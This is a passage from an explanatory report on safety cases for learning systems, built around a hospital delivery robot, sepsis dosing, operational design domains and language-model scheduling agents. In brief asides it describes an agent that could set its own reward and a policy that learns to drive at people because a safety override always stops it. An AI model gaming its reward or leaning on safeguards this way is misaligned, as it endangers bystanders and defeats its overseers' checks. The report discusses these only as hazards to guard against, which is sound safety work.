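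The Department for Transport's draft statement, published in June 2026, sets the minimum safety level at that of careful and competent human drivers. This is higher than the average, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. Another principle is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would cover part of Koopman's concern, though the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the date given in CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

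The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce statistically significant results, crash rates differ between types of road, and collision records accumulate only after a vehicle is allowed on the road. The Department's draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach with a more exact benchmark, defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

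Examiners can observe behaviour before a vehicle is on sale, which is an advantage. But the Department has to assume that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will have as few crashes as careful drivers. It acknowledges elsewhere in the consultation that self-driving vehicles differ from humans and may introduce different risks. A test designed around human mistakes could miss those risks.

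### Risk while the agent is learning

An agent that learns where people can get hurt poses a further problem, because it has to explore by trying actions before it knows how good they are. Bragg and Habli point out that an agent learns from bad outcomes as well as good ones, and that wrong decisions are especially likely early in operation. A bad outcome hurts nobody in a simulator, but in a hospital corridor the agent may bump into someone.

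Suppose the delivery robot learns on the job. In its first week it drives through half the crowds it meets, and after that it drives through one in twenty. With a crowd on one trip in five and a 2% chance of a bump each time it drives through, the results are:

| Period | Trips | Expected bumps | Bumps per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 350 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| Weeks 2 to 12 | 3,850 | 0.77 | 0.2 |
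| All twelve weeks | 4,200 | 1.47 | 0.35 |

The robot easily meets a limit of 1 bump per 1,000 trips on average over the twelve weeks. But people who used the corridor in the first week faced twice the limit, and people who came later got most of the benefit from what the robot learned. The hospital could apply the limit to each week separately, and this robot would then fail. The hospital could also move the early learning into a simulator, or to a closed corridor with volunteers.

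The benefits are uncertain too. Bragg and Habli suggest that a learning system might reduce risk in ways that no human had predicted, but nobody can rely on that before deployment. If the hospital counts such discoveries in advance, it can justify almost any risk in the first week. It would be more cautious to count only the benefits that trials have already shown, and to stop the learning if new ones don't appear.

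Some mistakes during learning add no risk. A robot that waits for an empty corridor to clear, for example, only loses time. The hospital should therefore count only the errors that could injure someone, because counting all of them would exaggerate the danger.

### Constraints that make people less safe

Designers can respond to risky exploration by forbidding more actions, but Bragg and Habli warn that, under certain conditions, excessive constraints might reduce overall safety. One reason is that a forbidden action may be the safe one. If the designers ban the robot from reversing, it can't back out of the way of an emergency bed.

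Another reason is that people still need the job done. Suppose the hospital makes its robot so cautious that it never injures anyone, but so slow that it can carry only a fifth of the parcels. Porters take the rest by trolley. If trolley injuries are proportional to the number of parcels carried, the trolleys injure 6.4 people a year, more than the six injured by the faster robot. Counting only the robot's injuries would favour the slow robot, even though the fast one results in fewer injuries across the hospital.

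The result reverses again for patients, since the porters' trolleys would now injure 1.6 patients a year and the faster robot would injure four. The hospital therefore has to decide how much the distribution of injuries matters before it can decide whether the constraint is excessive.

A similar concern came up in the British debate on self-driving vehicles, when one respondent told the Department for Transport that human drivers might become more aggressive around a vehicle that seemed too cautious. This is only a prediction, and any developer who dislikes a constraint can make a similar one to argue against it. A safety case that relies on such a prediction should estimate the harm with and without the constraint, including harm caused by whatever people use when the constrained system is too slow or unavailable.

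### Who decides and whose values count

An engineer can calculate that the robot would injure two more patients and four fewer staff each year, but the calculation doesn't settle whether that is acceptable. Bragg and Habli raise the same problem about AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal that a robot's only objective should be to realise human values. They ask whose values it should adopt, since people disagree about how to trade safety against privacy and liberty. For example, cameras that track everyone in the corridor might help the robot avoid collisions, but some patients would object.

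In reinforcement learning, designers make some of these choices when they set the reward. A penalty of 200 for a bump and a reward of 10 for a delivery make one bump as bad as twenty missed deliveries. The patients who may get bumped have probably never heard of this trade-off or agreed to it.

British regulators have tried to make such decisions more open. HSE published its first account of tolerable risk in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station. The document compared nuclear risks with other risks and explained the standards for reducing them, because HSE believed that the public should have accurate information about important industrial risks. *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, written for government decision-makers, recommends cost-benefit analysis to show where spending would prevent the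 most harm, and explicit steps to find out what worries the public and why.

Consulting people doesn't guarantee agreement, but it lets those who must choose a standard learn what the objections are. When an earlier British government proposed the careful and competent driver as its standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that self-driving vehicles could meet this one. In later workshops for the Department for Transport, people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was above the average driver's.

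*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to bring these choices into the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is balanced because it covers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. It is integrated because it connects the social and ethical reasoning to the technical evidence, so that a reader can trace one to the other. It is grounded in established safety practice, including the principle that effort should be proportionate to the risk.

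For the delivery robot, the ethical part of such an argument would list who benefits and who bears the risk. The hospital saves money and the staff suffer fewer injuries, while patients suffer more. Whoever writes the safety case would then have to explain why patients should accept this, or change the robot so that patients don't have to. The technical part would show that the robot's training and tests reflect the decision, for example by counting patients' injuries separately from everyone else's.

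The BIG argument doesn't set a numerical limit on risk, so two hospitals could follow it and choose different limits. But it makes it harder for managers at either hospital to decide alone, because they benefit from the savings and are rarely exposed to the risk themselves, unlike patients on crutches in the corridor.

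## Where the system ends and the environment begins

Once the hospital has chosen a limit, such as one bump per 1,000 trips, it has to decide whether the limit applies to the trained policy, the robot that runs the policy, or the robot together with the porters who load it. Reinforcement-learning researchers and safety engineers both separate the thing they study from its surroundings, but they put the boundary in different places.

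### Two ways to draw the line

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treat anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, because the agent can send a command to a motor but can't make a jammed one turn. The battery is also part of the environment. The can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* observes its charge level as part of the state and chooses whether to search, wait or recharge.

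The reward calculation also belongs to the environment, even if it runs on the robot's own computer. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward wouldn't need to deliver anything. The boundary doesn't depend on what the agent knows. An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still fail at the task, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

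A safety engineer counts the motors, sensors, battery and computer as parts of the system, because the manufacturer chose them and is responsible if they fail. The environment is what lies outside the robot's casing, such as the corridor and the people in it. In reinforcement learning, much of the robot's own equipment also counts as environment, because it lies outside the policy. The team that trains the policy may therefore take the brakes as given, while the safety engineer assumes that the team tested the policy with realistic brakes. In that case, neither has evidence that the policy is safe with the robot's actual brakes.

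Designers can also move the reinforcement-learning boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto point out that a driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, the turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. The delivery robot's policy chooses only whether to drive or wait, and a conventional controller turns "drive" into motor voltages. If the robot pulls away so sharply that it knocks someone over, the engineers have to fix the controller. If the policy set the voltages itself, they would have to deal with sharp starts during training.

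The software that labels the corridor "crowded" or "clear" can go on either side of the line, and the choice affects what a test measures. Suppose the policy always waits for a crowd to clear. If testers give it the correct labels, it never drives through a crowd. But suppose the software misses a crowd one time in twenty, independently each time it looks. The robot looks again at every step while it waits, so its chance q of driving through a crowd is higher than 5%:

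q = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.095.

If the robot meets 200 crowds in 1,000 trips, with a 2% chance of a bump each time, it bumps into about 0.38 people per 1,000 trips. If the software missed one crowd in seven, the rate would reach the limit of 1 per 1,000, even if the policy responded correctly to every label it received.

### Four boundaries for the delivery robot

A safety override is a separate mechanism that replaces the policy's action with a safer one. Imrie and colleagues suggest adding one to their simulated goods vehicle if its policy fails the final tests. Suppose the delivery robot has an override that limits its speed and stops the motors when a sensor detects someone within half a metre. The hospital could then draw the boundary in four places:

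| What the claim covers | Hazards that become visible | Who must supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Driving through a crowd that the software has labelled correctly | The team that trained the policy |
| Policy with its safety override | Stopping too late, or stopping where the robot blocks an emergency bed | That team and the engineers who built the override |
| Whole robot | Missed crowds, worn brakes, a battery fire, fingers caught in the parcel hatch | All of them, plus the manufacturer and its suppliers |
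| Robot with its operators | Porters overloading the robot, disabling the override to save time, or getting hurt while retrieving it | All of them, plus the hospital |

The widest claim is closest to what patients care about, but it needs evidence from people who may never have met. A narrow claim is easier to support and can still be useful in a larger case. However, Paterson and colleagues warn that a safety claim about a learned component makes sense only for a particular system, role, environment and set of hazards.

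Their example is software that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. They require it to detect a sign correctly in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. These figures depend on the car's top speed and brakes, the camera's frame rate, and how many detections the car's decision software needs before it reacts. The team that builds the detector can show that it meets the requirement, but assumes in the component's safety case that the requirement is right. Someone responsible for the whole car has to show that it would stop in time.

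Imrie and colleagues describe two hazards that a test of navigation alone could miss. Their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could still earn a high reward but might be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. If it breaks down after a collision, the people who retrieve it are at risk, so the collision limit protects them even though they may be nowhere near the vehicle when it crashes.

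The policy and the override also need testing together, because the override is part of the agent's environment. If the robot trained without it, the override may stop the robot in the middle of a crowd, a situation the policy never encountered in training. If the robot trained with it, the policy may learn to drive straight at people because the override always stops the robot in time. If the override then failed, the policy would be much more dangerous than it had looked.

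### A hazard that depends on two doses

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses remain uncertain. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) adapts an existing reinforcement-learning model that recommends doses and presents a safety case for using it.

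Here, "the system" means the whole clinical workflow. A doctor states a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, then makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Asking the doctor first lets researchers measure how much the agent influences the decision, whereas most advisory software shows its recommendation first.

Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers examined how vasopressor treatment could go wrong. One of the six hazards they identified was a sudden change between consecutive doses. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, while a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a change in dose acts quickly.

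Someone who checked the model's recommendations one at a time could easily miss this hazard, because each dose might be reasonable for the patient's condition at that moment. The danger comes from the jump between doses. To see it, the team needed to know what the patient was already receiving, how fast the drug acts and that doctors normally change the dose gradually. The usual performance measure didn't help. An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), estimated that the original policy would perform better than the safer one trained to replace it.

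The 2021 team then worked backwards through the workflow and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. These included a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's miscalculation and test results from the wrong patient. Another was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, which could lead a doctor to accept a dangerous recommendation. Only five of the 19 concerned the design and training of the model.

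One resulting requirement was that the model's inputs be sufficient to control sudden changes in dose. The original model's state did not include the change in dose, so Jia and colleagues added an input that compares the current dose with the previous one. They also added a training penalty for changes of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, roughly a jump between no vasopressor and the highest dose range.

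They tested the policies on the records of 2,160 patients:

| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one jump above 0.75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 | 3% |
| Original policy | 756 | 35% |
| Modified policy | 170 | 8% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the modified policy meets their requirement for sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice". That conclusion is generous, since the policy still makes sudden changes at nearly three times the doctors' rate and the requirement doesn't define "close". They also made both changes to the model at once, so the results don't show how much the new input helped.

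The larger gap is that the claim covers the whole workflow, but these tests used old records, so no doctor had the chance to reject a bad recommendation or to accept one too readily. The doctor might or might not make the system much safer than the model alone. Still, the engineers might never have counted the jumps without the wider analysis.

### A safety case for a finished component

Jia and colleagues could change their model because they analysed its safety during development. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) starts with a component that other researchers had already trained and tested. The component helps a Quanser QCar, a scale-model self-driving car, cross a four-way junction without traffic lights. The tests took place indoors, with at most four cars and no other objects.

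Sivakumar used AMLAS, a method Paterson and colleagues developed for assuring learned components. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Sivakumar applied only the scope, requirements and deployment stages because the developers had already finished the work for the other three.

Even after training is finished, a reader of the safety case would want to know why the training included these kinds of drivers and not others, and whether anyone independent had tried to make the car crash. Sivakumar relied on the original researchers' published results instead. Imrie and colleagues call this approach "post hoc" and contrast it with their own, which starts before training.

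One requirement was that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, although the safety goal was to prevent them. The evidence included four scenarios in which every car crossed safely. If each scenario was a single crossing, this is weak evidence, because a car that crashed on 10% of crossings would still complete four safely about 66% of the time.

Another difficulty is that the safety goals concern the car, while the top-level claim concerns the learning algorithm. A separate, conventional controller steers the car. If that controller failed, the car could crash even though the learned component had chosen the right action.

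A safety case for a finished component can still be worthwhile. Many companies buy components they did not help train, and writing the case may reveal that they need more tests or a better override, although it can't recover training records that nobody kept. Sivakumar proposed a further phase, in which engineers would check which parts of the case to redo after a change, but did not carry it out.

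### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The claim about the delivery robot covers "policy version 3 without further learning". Testers can run this frozen policy as often as they like without changing it. If the robot kept learning, "the delivery robot" would refer to a series of policies.

The hospital could make a separate claim about each version, but it wouldn't have time to test them all. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot bumps into someone on at most 1 trip in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trips without a bump, or 60 days at 50 trips a day. If the robot updated its policy every night, it would make only 50 trips with each version, so the hospital would have to update it less often or rely on a simulator.

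The safety case could instead claim that the learning process will produce only acceptably safe policies. Bragg and Habli's goal of safe reconfiguration is a claim of this kind. Such a claim is much harder to support, because it covers policies that don't exist yet and depends on experiences the robot hasn't had.

Another option is to base most of the safety argument on an override that doesn't learn. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments for a safety monitor used with a learned component, and for systems that change over time. An override can keep the robot below a speed limit whatever the policy has learned. It is less useful against hazards that are hard to express as a simple rule, such as a robot gradually learning to wait in front of fire exits.

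Learning can also change what the agent controls. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. The delivery robot might at first wait for crowds to clear, then learn that people step aside if it creeps forward. A hazard analysis that assumed the robot has no effect on how quickly crowds clear would then be wrong, and patients on crutches might not be able to move in time.

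Even when the policy is frozen, the rest of the system can change. Brakes wear out, and people change how they work. Jia and colleagues suggest that, once doctors have good reason to trust the sepsis model, the hospital could stop asking them to state a dose before seeing the model's recommendation. This might make automation bias worse, even though the model would be the same. A safety case for the whole workflow would need new evidence for that change, but one for the model alone wouldn't cover it.

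### Language-model agents with parts from several suppliers

Suppose the hospital also uses a language-model agent to schedule the robot's trips. One company supplies the model, another supplies the software tools that send orders to the robot, and the hospital's IT department sets the agent's permissions. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the tools and permissions are part of the agent's environment if the agent can't change them at will. A safety engineer would count the model, tools, and permissions as parts of the system, because a change to any of them can create a hazard.

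The scheduler is also part of the environment of the policy that drives the robot. Sutton and Barto allow for several agents in one machine, where one agent's high-level decisions form part of the state another agent faces. If the scheduler moved most deliveries to visiting hours, more than one trip in five might start in a crowd. The robot would then operate outside the conditions of its safety claim, even with the same policy and hardware. The company that built the language model could hardly have tested for this, since it knows nothing about the corridor.

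Permissions matter just as much. An agent that can only read the delivery list can't make the robot go faster, but it might if it could also edit the robot's settings. The coding-agent case described earlier therefore counted permissions as part of the agent.

Sutton and Barto's idea of absolute control suggests that a safeguard should be outside the agent's control but inside the system, so that somebody has to supply evidence for it. If the scheduler can raise the robot's speed limit, the safety case can't rely on that limit to protect people when the scheduler makes a bad decision.

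The hospital may not know when the system changes. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps the product name, the hospital's test results will apply to an agent that it no longer runs. Its contract should therefore fix the model version, or at least require notice of changes and access to test records. The hospital also has less guidance to follow, because AMLAS focuses on conventional learned components rather than large language models. Each supplier can test its own part, but only the hospital knows how the parts fit together. Unless it tests them together or pays someone else to, nobody will have evidence about the system that patients encounter.

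## Describing the environment in which the claim holds

The claim about the delivery robot specifies a corridor, a period of the day and a limit on how many trips start in a crowd. A safety engineer would also want to know whether the corridor has glass doors, how dark it gets in winter and whether children use it. But a full inventory of the corridor would run to thousands of entries, most with no effect on safety, so the engineers need a way to choose which to include.

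### Domain, capabilities and scenarios

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins, 2024) describes the context in three parts. The operational domain model covers where and when the system works and what it may meet there. The autonomous capabilities are the tasks the system performs without human control. The operating scenarios are the sequences of actions and events that can occur during those tasks. For the delivery robot, glass doors belong in the domain model, driving and waiting are capabilities, and meeting a hospital bed at a blind corner is a scenario.

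Operating scenarios can exclude parts of the area where a system is used. In an example from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining operating scenarios*, a self-driving car drives inside York's outer ring road, but its scenarios exclude all pedestrianised streets, even at times when other vehicles may use them.

Engineers need all three parts to analyse a single fault. Suppose the front laser scanner fails on a shuttle that carries passengers between an airport and its car parks. The danger depends on what the shuttle can still do, whether it is raining and whether it is approaching a pedestrian crossing. Developers have to find more of these situations in advance for an autonomous vehicle than for a conventional one, because it may have no driver who might cope with a situation the analysts missed.

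Osborne and Hawkins reject describing the environment by cataloguing every object the system could meet. For a robot in an office, analysts would have to record people's heights, clothes and headgear, and the colour and texture of the furniture. Designers might then add sensors to identify things that the robot only needs to avoid, and detection software might fit the catalogue too closely. Early in the design, nobody knows which of these details affect safety.

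Osborne and Hawkins start with a rough description of the environment, such as "moving objects" and "fixed objects", and add detail when the safety analysis shows it is needed. For example, the first description might include moisture but not rain. Once the designers have chosen tyres and cameras, they can tell whether moisture matters because it makes the floor slippery or because it blurs a lens. Each design decision leads to another round of description, analysis and safety requirements.

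One team described the environment for a robot that delivers small packages in a university building. Their first description listed rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift, and marked stairs and toilets as off limits. After choosing sensors, the team added the building's lighting and three objects that the sensors might miss: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light. The team also identified dangerous combinations of conditions. For example, the robot would be effectively blind if the lights failed, the light level fell to 11 lux or less and the infrared camera broke down.

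This method is much more efficient than a catalogue, but the description includes a detail only if somebody asks the right question about it. Osborne and Hawkins have tried the method on only one application.

### The disagreement over operational design domains

Car engineers usually call the description of a vehicle's surroundings its operational design domain. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions of the term, some of which conflict. One covers the conditions the designers built the system for. Another covers everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, and a third the domain in which an automated vehicle can operate safely.

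How the developer defines the domain matters to a safety case. If the domain is wherever the car can operate safely, the claim "this car is safe within its domain" is true by definition, and a crash only shows that the domain was smaller than the developer thought. If the domain is everything on the road, the car can never leave it. It is better to define the domain as the conditions the designers built the car for, because the developer can write them down before testing and the tests can then prove the claim false.

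Osborne and Hawkins introduced the term "operational domain model" partly to avoid this confusion. However, SACE, which they both helped write, defines the model as the scope within which engineers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe. This definition also sounds circular, although SACE requires the developer to argue for the model with evidence.

Even with an agreed definition, someone has to decide how to treat things that nobody listed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) reports that *OpenODD*, a format for writing these descriptions, can treat anything unlisted as outside the domain (restrictive mode) or inside it (permissive mode). If the hospital's description doesn't mention wheelchairs, then in permissive mode the hospital is claiming that the robot is safe around them, perhaps without having tested it. In restrictive mode, the hospital makes no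 claim about wheelchairs, but the robot has to recognise one and stop relying on its normal behaviour.

### From definition to validation in SACE

The first stage of SACE turns the three-part context into four activities:

| Activity | Result for the delivery robot | How the hospital checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the capabilities | The robot drives and waits alone; a porter loads and unloads it | Agreement with the people who will use it |
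| Define the domain model | The corridor, its hours, its doors and the people in it | A review of the scope and level of detail |
| Define the scenarios | A patient and the robot approach a blind corner from opposite directions | Expert review, simulation and records from robots in service |
| Write the argument | A claim that the context is complete and correct | The results of the two checks above |

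Much of the difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the word "door" omits an important difference, because some sensors can't detect translucent doors. Similarly, "people" may be too broad for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, where children and adults need separate entries. But each new entry multiplies the number of combinations to consider. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

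Records from service are probably the best check on the scenarios, since engineers can search them for events the list left out. A new kind of robot has no such records, so the first description of its environment depends mainly on reviewers' experience. Simulating the scenarios can help reviewers understand them, but can't reveal a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

The argument pattern from Hawkins and colleagues also requires a context that "completely and correctly" defines the scope of safe operation. They acknowledge that nobody can list every scenario in a complex open environment such as a city street, so nobody can fully meet this requirement there.

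### From a description to a decision process

An agent can't train on a sentence about a corridor. Engineers first have to turn the description into a decision process, which means choosing values that the description may never have mentioned:

| Part of the decision process | Possible entry for the delivery robot | Source |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | Crowded or clear, light level, battery charge, position | Domain model |
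| Starting states | One trip in five starts in a crowd | Counts in the corridor |
| Transition probabilities | A crowd clears with probability one half at each step | Timed observations |
| Other actors | People step aside, stop or keep walking | Scenarios and observations |
| Episode length | One trip, with at most 60 steps | Battery life and delivery times |
| Ending conditions | Delivery, collision, flat battery or a porter taking over | Capabilities and scenarios |

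Other people are the hardest part to model. The simple version of the robot's decision process represents pedestrians only as a 2% chance of a bump when the robot drives through a crowd. That figure depends on both how the robot moves and how people react, so it could be wrong for a ward where many patients can't step aside quickly.

The description should also cover how episodes end. If every training episode ends at delivery, the agent learns nothing about where to stand afterwards and may stop in front of a fire exit. Imrie and colleagues let training episodes run for 500 steps so that the agent could explore more, but their tests ended when the vehicle's energy ran out, which took only 250 steps. This choice is reasonable, but it means that the agent was trained in a different decision process from the one in which it was tested.

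Translating requirements into formulas can also introduce simple mistakes. Imrie and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of their vehicle's missions, with probabilities from 5,000 trials, so that software could check it against the safety requirements. Their published formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions. The results were a 60.4% success rate and a 5.8% collision rate, which suggests that the mistake is only in the write-up.

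### The same objects but a different risk

Consider the version of the delivery robot that waits for crowds to clear, but whose software misses a crowd one time in twenty. Three hospital corridors contain the same things: doors, beds, trolleys, adults, children and occasional crowds. They differ in how often people are in the robot's path, and for how long:

| Corridor | Trips that start in a crowd | Chance that a crowd clears at each step | Bumps per 1,000 trips |
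|---|---|---|---|
| Ground floor | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 0.38 |
| Outpatient clinic | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.95 |
| Lift lobby | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1.38 |

The robot meets its limit of 1 bump per 1,000 trips in the first two corridors and exceeds it in the lift lobby. Crowds are no more common there than on the ground floor, but they last longer, so the software has more chances to miss one. A list of objects would be identical for all three corridors, so the hospital also needs their frequencies to work out the risk.

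Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, makes the same point with software that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%, so neither result describes what a customer there would get, even though both testers did their work properly.

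Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the description. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, for example, that summer is usually warmer than winter. An algorithm then fills in the probabilities of the combinations. Engineers don't have to write out an enormous table by hand, but someone still has to supply good initial figures.

Frequencies matter in the same way for the goods vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained, which did worse when it started close to the obstacle. In the verification team's trials, its success rate was 57.6% from there and 60.8% from random positions. If those were its true rates, it would meet its 60% requirement only at sites where at most about a quarter of missions started close to the obstacle. That fraction is rough, but it shows why a safety case has to include the frequency of each kind of start.

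Some methods deliberately leave out how often conditions occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) constructs a domain automatically from recorded conditions. The method merges duplicate records, so a condition that occurred a thousand times affects the domain's shape no more than one that occurred once. The resulting domain suits a monitor that only checks whether the system is still inside it, but the hospital couldn't use it to estimate how many bumps to expect there.

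### The simulator as a set of claims

Once engineers put the decision process into a simulator, its probabilities become claims about the hospital. Imrie and colleagues take four properties that engineers use to judge training data and apply them to simulators:

| Property | Claim about the hospital simulator | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The policy receives the same kinds of input as on the real robot | Simulated sensors detect glass doors that the real ones miss |
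| Accuracy | Crowds and brakes behave as they do in the hospital | Real crowds last ten steps on average, not two |
| Balance | The policy gets enough practice in each important situation | Only 3 of 10,000 training trips include a wheelchair |
| Completeness | The simulator covers the whole described environment | Every simulated trip takes place in daylight |

Some of these claims are easy to check. The waiting robot stays within its limit on the ground floor only if crowds have at least a 16% chance of clearing at each step, and so last at most about six steps on average. A porter could test this by timing crowds for a few days. The porter might also find that crowds around a broken lift last much longer than others. The state would then have to include why the crowd formed for the decision process to remain Markov.

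The right mix of situations differs between training and testing. Engineers can train the robot with a crowd on every second trip to give it more practice with crowds, but if they measured its bump rate on the same mix, they would get 0.95 per 1,000 trips instead of 0.38. Wiesbrock wants tests to contain each situation in proportion to how often it occurs, but then rare dangers hardly appear in them. The extra trials close to the obstacle, for example, exposed a weakness that the random trials had missed. Testers can look for such weaknesses and still measure the real bump rate by testing rare situations separately and then weighting the results by how often each situation occurs.

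Imrie and colleagues tested accuracy less than the other properties. They write that their simulator can capture the vehicle and its environment "perfectly", but this is easy to achieve because the vehicle exists only in the simulator. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### Environments made of files, accounts and other agents

The language-model agent that schedules the robot's trips never enters the corridor, so its environment consists of the delivery list, the robot's settings, staff accounts, any web pages it reads, and the people and other agents who change these while it works. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) separates the knowledge such an agent relies on from the systems it acts on and the place where its actions get checked. This is useful because an out-of-date policy document can mislead the agent even if every tool works.

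A decision process can describe this environment too. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) models an agent's task with a starting state, a required end state, a safety condition and a limit on how long the agent can work. Some of the agent's operations only read data, while others change it reversibly or irreversibly. The agent may see only part of the stored data, so two interfaces to the same database can give it different information. The agent can also be right to stop early, for instance if a porter has changed a delivery since it last read the list.

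How often each situation occurs also matters. A scheduler that overwrites other people's changes may do little harm if staff edit the list once a month, but not if they edit it every few minutes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measured how often models made only safe tool calls in different kinds of work. A Claude model did so in 98% of human-resources scenarios but in 49% of software-operations scenarios. If a company's tasks resembled these scenarios, the model's overall rate would be about 93% with nine human-resources tasks for every software task, and about 74% with equal numbers. Results for one model may not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 did better in software operations (38%) than in pharmaceuticals (16%), while Claude did much worse in software operations (49%) than in pharmaceuticals (90%).

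General-purpose models have no single environment to describe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that this makes it intractable to assess their safety in general, and that developers should assess each use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify particular aircraft designs, not "generic" aircraft. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) also warns that generality makes it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before deployment.

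Khlaaf proposes a domain description with five headings: the application, the people involved, the points through which harm or attack can reach the system, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. It works well as a checklist for finding hazards but is less precise as a description of the environment, because it mixes surroundings with parts of the system, such as the model's source code, and has no place to record how often each condition occurs.

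Developers can also make the environment smaller. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts general-purpose agents with ones with tools for a fixed range of tasks, such as an airline agent that can only look up tickets and handle refunds. If the hospital's scheduler can edit only the delivery list, its safety case must cover far fewer situations.

### A proposed design domain for language-model agents

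Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an agent's operational design domain more formally, as a certified subset of the world states the agent could reach. Five kinds of condition determine whether a state is in the subset: physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, context such as time and occupancy, rules about authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. The last two are useful additions for software agents, which can do harm where nothing physical stops them.

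Inside the domain, a separate "autonomy envelope" sets the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. For example, the scheduler might be allowed to move ten deliveries before a porter has to approve the next batch. This is probably the most practical part of the proposal because a hospital could apply it without describing every possible state of its computers.

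The worked example in Bensalem and colleagues' framework is a care-home robot that skips a room where a clinical procedure is under way and slows down in a dim corridor. They don't show how to decide which websites or files fall inside the domain, and a website can change between two visits. The framework covers only one agent at a time, and they leave open what to do when the environment drifts.

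They also treat the five kinds of condition as separately certifiable, though they acknowledge that the conditions may interact. This seems risky, because in Osborne and Hawkins's tests light levels and sensor faults were most dangerous in combination. A scheduler allowed both to edit the robot's settings and to read messages from strangers could have the same problem, even if either would be acceptable alone.

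The proposal by Bensalem and colleagues uses illustrative numbers. It assumes that the check on the environment works 90% of the time, and in the example the whole system is then safe about 86% of the time. The 90% draws on a finding that language models fail to detect about 12% of off-topic questions. Detecting that a corridor is too dark or a file is out of date is quite different, so a developer would need new measurements for either.

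### Whether anyone can describe an open world

All of these methods face the objection that the real world is too rich to describe. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) argues that a public environment has infinitely many characteristics and interactions, and that new ones keep appearing after a system is released. According to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), even a single road junction can vary almost endlessly at the pixel level, so any description must be coarse. People who write such descriptions mostly agree. Christensen and colleagues call them approximations, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy advises authors to state their assumptions because a complete set of scenarios is rarely, if ever, possible.

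The objection succeeds against SACE's demand for completeness, if that demand is taken literally, but it is much weaker against a claim about an average rate. Trips in the real corridor include whatever is there, whether or not anyone listed it. If the robot makes 3,000 ordinary trips without a bump, the hospital has good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, even if nobody recorded details such as visitors' hats. Simulated trips can't cover unlisted details in this way, because a simulator contains only what its programmers put in.

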